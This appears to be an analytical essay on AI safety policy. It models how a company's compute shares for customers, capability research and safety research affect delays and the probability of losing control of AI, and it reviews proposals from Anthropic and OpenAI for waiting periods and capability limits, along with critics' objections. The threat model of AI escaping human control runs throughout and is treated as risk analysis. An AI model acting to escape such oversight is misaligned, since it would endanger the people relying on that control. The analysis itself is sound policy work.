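If the pace of research is assumed to scale with the square root of compute, cutting the share to 5 percent, a tenth of the full amount, slows research to about 32 percent of full pace. The square root reflects diminishing returns, since a team with fewer chips would presumably drop its least promising experiments first. A field that depended on a few huge training runs might slow down much more.

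The model covers a "takeoff period". It begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months. The company's compute doubles every six months, which shortens the delay from any cut. In Gan's scenario, the number of months to the end is

$$T = 12 \log_2\left(1 + \frac{1.83}{m}\right)$$

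| Share for capability research | Pace compared with full speed | Months to the end | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 18.0 | 0 |
| 25% | 71% | 22.1 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 45% | 28.2 | 10.2 |
| 5% | 32% | 33.1 | 15.1 |

Halving the share delays the end by only about four months. The AI Futures Project's 5 percent would delay it by 15 months if the safety research did not advance capabilities. But the group assumes that this research would advance them as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so the row for 10 percent gives the better estimate.

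### From 75 to 51 percent

Safety research in the model builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the risk of losing control of AI. At any moment, the risk is $e^{-S}$ times what it would be with no such knowledge. The stock grows each month by

$$0.086 \times \left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

At the starting share, half of a company's learning comes from studying the models it has deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. After 18 months at 5 percent, *S* is 1.55, and the risk at that moment is 21 percent of what it would be without any knowledge.

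Gan then limits how much customers can lose. In the main case, they give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. If the company takes the compute from customers at a constant rate, their share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, and the share for safety rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. The risk after 18 months is then 12 percent of what it would be without knowledge, instead of 21 percent.

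The company does even better if it concentrates the safety compute early in the period, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. These results are consistent because the cumulative hazard, which is the risk summed over the period, falls by nearly half in both cases.

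These figures depend on other people's guesses. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also guessed that a well-run system of risk limits could reduce the probability to 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. For the 25 percent case, Gan assumes that the same pause would reduce the probability to 10 percent. If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, extra compute would bring a smaller improvement.

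Capability research also keeps its full 50 percent in this result, so the improvement comes entirely from moving compute from customers to safety, and capabilities arrive no later. The finding supports reserving compute for safety research but is not evidence that slowing capability research would help. The best rule Gan tested that also allowed cuts to capability research improved the result by less than one percentage point.

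### Customers or capability research

If the compute for safety research comes from customers' share, they get less service now. If it comes from capability research, they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the takeoff period ends. Gan compares the two sources by how much each reduces total risk per unit of lost service.

| Can the freed chips serve customers afterwards? | Customers' share afterwards | Reduction in risk if customers supply the compute | Reduction if capability research does | Better source |
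|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, all of them | 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| No, none of them | 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff period. If the share is higher, customers gain so much from reaching the end of that period that they are better off giving up some service now than waiting. If it is lower, they lose little by waiting, and slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability.

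The best source also depends on how a company uses its compute now. The more it spends on capability research, the less it loses by cutting a little. If capability research uses more than about 64 percent of the compute, it is the better source even when all the freed chips can serve customers. Gan notes that, according to one leading lab's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes safety research and other internal uses, so it doesn't prove that capability research exceeds 64 percent, but it does suggest that capability research should supply at least part of the compute. The case for using capability research is also stronger for a larger safety programme, because each further chip taken from customers harms them more than the last.

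### Compute without people to direct it

Gan's model assumes, in its main case, that a given share of safety compute adds to safety knowledge at a constant rate. The model also allows research productivity to change as AI becomes more capable, but its equation has no term for the capacity to choose questions, build tests and check answers.

Anthropic's ten-failures experiment gives reason to doubt this assumption. Until somebody supplied better measures, extra compute for agents that had only one benchmark would probably have produced more methods that failed on other tests.

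In Gan's main case, roughly tripling safety research's share of computing power speeds up learning by 36 percent. The shortage of people and tests could reduce that gain.

| Gain in learning from the extra compute | *S* after 18 months | Risk then, compared with no safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 36%, as in the model | 2.11 | 12% |
| 18% | 1.83 | 16% |
| None | 1.55 | 21% |

In the last row, customers have given up two months' worth of service and the probability of catastrophe is still 75 percent. Gan's assumption could also be too pessimistic. If agents learned to do the checking reliably, each chip might produce more knowledge than Gan assumes, and reserved compute would be worth more.

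A shortage of people also changes which policy looks best. Gan finds that slowing capability research becomes more attractive when much of the progress on safety happens without dedicated compute, because that progress gets more time. Research waiting for a reviewer is an example, since more chips won't shorten the wait but a later deadline lets the reviewer finish. The argument works only if people use the time well. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as in the main case, taking compute from capability research would reduce risk less than taking it from customers, because the company would spend longer exposed to dangerous models while learning little.

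The same problem affects timing. Gan's result favours spending heavily on safety early, whereas the AI Futures Project would start at 5 percent and increase the share later. Gan assumes that the compute is useful from the first day. The AI Futures Project expects to need time to find out whether its rule works, and safety teams may also need that time to prepare. A team that was unprepared for a sixfold increase would waste much of the early compute that is valuable in Gan's model.

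### A waiting period for new models

Other proposals would directly give safety research more time. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader pacing of the most advanced AI.

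Under the speed limit, a company that trained a more advanced model would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

Anthropic's rule covers research aimed at improving capabilities, so alignment researchers could use the new model immediately. They would have the company's best research agent to themselves for two weeks, which would partly offset the advantages that agents give capability research. But someone would have to decide which work counts as alignment research, and the AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator can do this reliably. In its own version of the rule, which has a nine-month wait, the group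 would ideally exempt safety research, but it would drop the exemption if companies could exploit it too easily.

How much alignment research fits into a waiting period depends on who does it. In the ten-failures experiment, a team of agents worked on one failure for up to 48 hours, so one team could work through seven failures in 14 days. METR's review of a single section of Anthropic's February risk report took 63 days from start to publication. A two-week wait is long enough for agents to try many fixes but too short for outsiders to review the case for the model's safety. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow about one such review.

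Anthropic has also delayed the start of pre-training for its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment. The delay has freed staff as well as chips. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Neither a minimum share of compute nor a waiting period would require a company to reassign staff. If people are scarcer than compute, these moves may be the most useful part of the slowdown, although the new arrivals will need time to learn the work.

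Amodei thinks pausing AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

### Limits on how far AI can surpass people

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in alignment, safety and security grew, and as people became more capable. Altman and Brockman also argue that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned.

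A shared limit needs a shared measure. Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_j$ to the word that actually came *j*th in a text of *N* words, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

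A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit could forbid companies from training models whose perplexity falls below a set value.

Regulators can use perplexity to measure capability, but they have no comparable measure of whether safeguards are good enough for the next level. Deciding that requires the kind of overall safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues think people could get badly wrong. OpenAI's proposal would therefore make further progress depend on sound alignment research, but it doesn't include the staff, compute or independent review that such research needs.

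In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a "way of saying there are no limits". That criticism would be fair if each company could loosen its own limits whenever it became more confident, but it is too harsh if independent assessors set the levels and judge the safeguards.

### Capture, lost benefits and China

The Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) presents these appeals as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves to control what they are building. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests they may have another motive, to protect their position from new competitors. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to an Axios report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind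 and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Sacks had been suspicious since September, when he suggested that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

Some of Amodei's requests don't fit this explanation well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him asking that states remain free to pass stronger rules in most areas, and that companies remain liable for harm even when they comply with AI law. A company that wanted a comfortable federal rule would usually ask for the opposite.

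The critics' worry applies more directly to the AI Futures Project's 70 percent rule, though the group is not an AI company. An established company can meet the rule because it already has customers, but a new one may need years of research before it has anything to sell. It would have to leave most of its chips idle or give up research it needs. A non-profit such as LawZero would have the same problem if the rule covered it. Lawmakers could reduce the damage by exempting developers below a certain level of compute or capability.

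Slowing down would also harm everyone who would benefit from better AI. Amodei, who believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, accepts that holding it back would deprive people of such benefits. Gan's limit on lost services accounts for part of this harm, but it measures the value of AI services to customers and does not separately count patients who die before a cure arrives. The 70 percent rule would spread the harm unevenly, because customers would get more computing power for existing models than they do today, while benefits that need more capable models would come later.

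The objection about China is that a slowdown in the United States would let Chinese companies catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need around a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China relies heavily on copying their models and methods. By Gan's formula, giving capability research 5 percent of computing power throughout the takeoff period would cause a 15-month delay, which is longer than the year China would need. If safety research also helps capability, as the group assumes, the delay would be about 10 months. The comparison is rough, since China would need longer to catch up with companies that were still making progress, and the group would let them speed up again if China came close.

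Compulsory publication could shorten the lead, because Chinese companies could read the research too. Poor security could shorten it even more. The AI Futures Project points out that if companies race ahead without protecting their models, China may steal them. Time spent on security could therefore preserve the lead. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during the recent slowdown.

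Other critics think the proposals are much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström first read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow down to 50, but now thinks 85 is more accurate, and insists that the driver has to stop. Häggström supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations of models to become dangerously capable. Fourteen days for each would total at most 84 days. At 60 to 90 days each, the total could reach 12 to 18 months, which is enough time for several outside reviews but could use up the whole American lead unless China slowed down as well.
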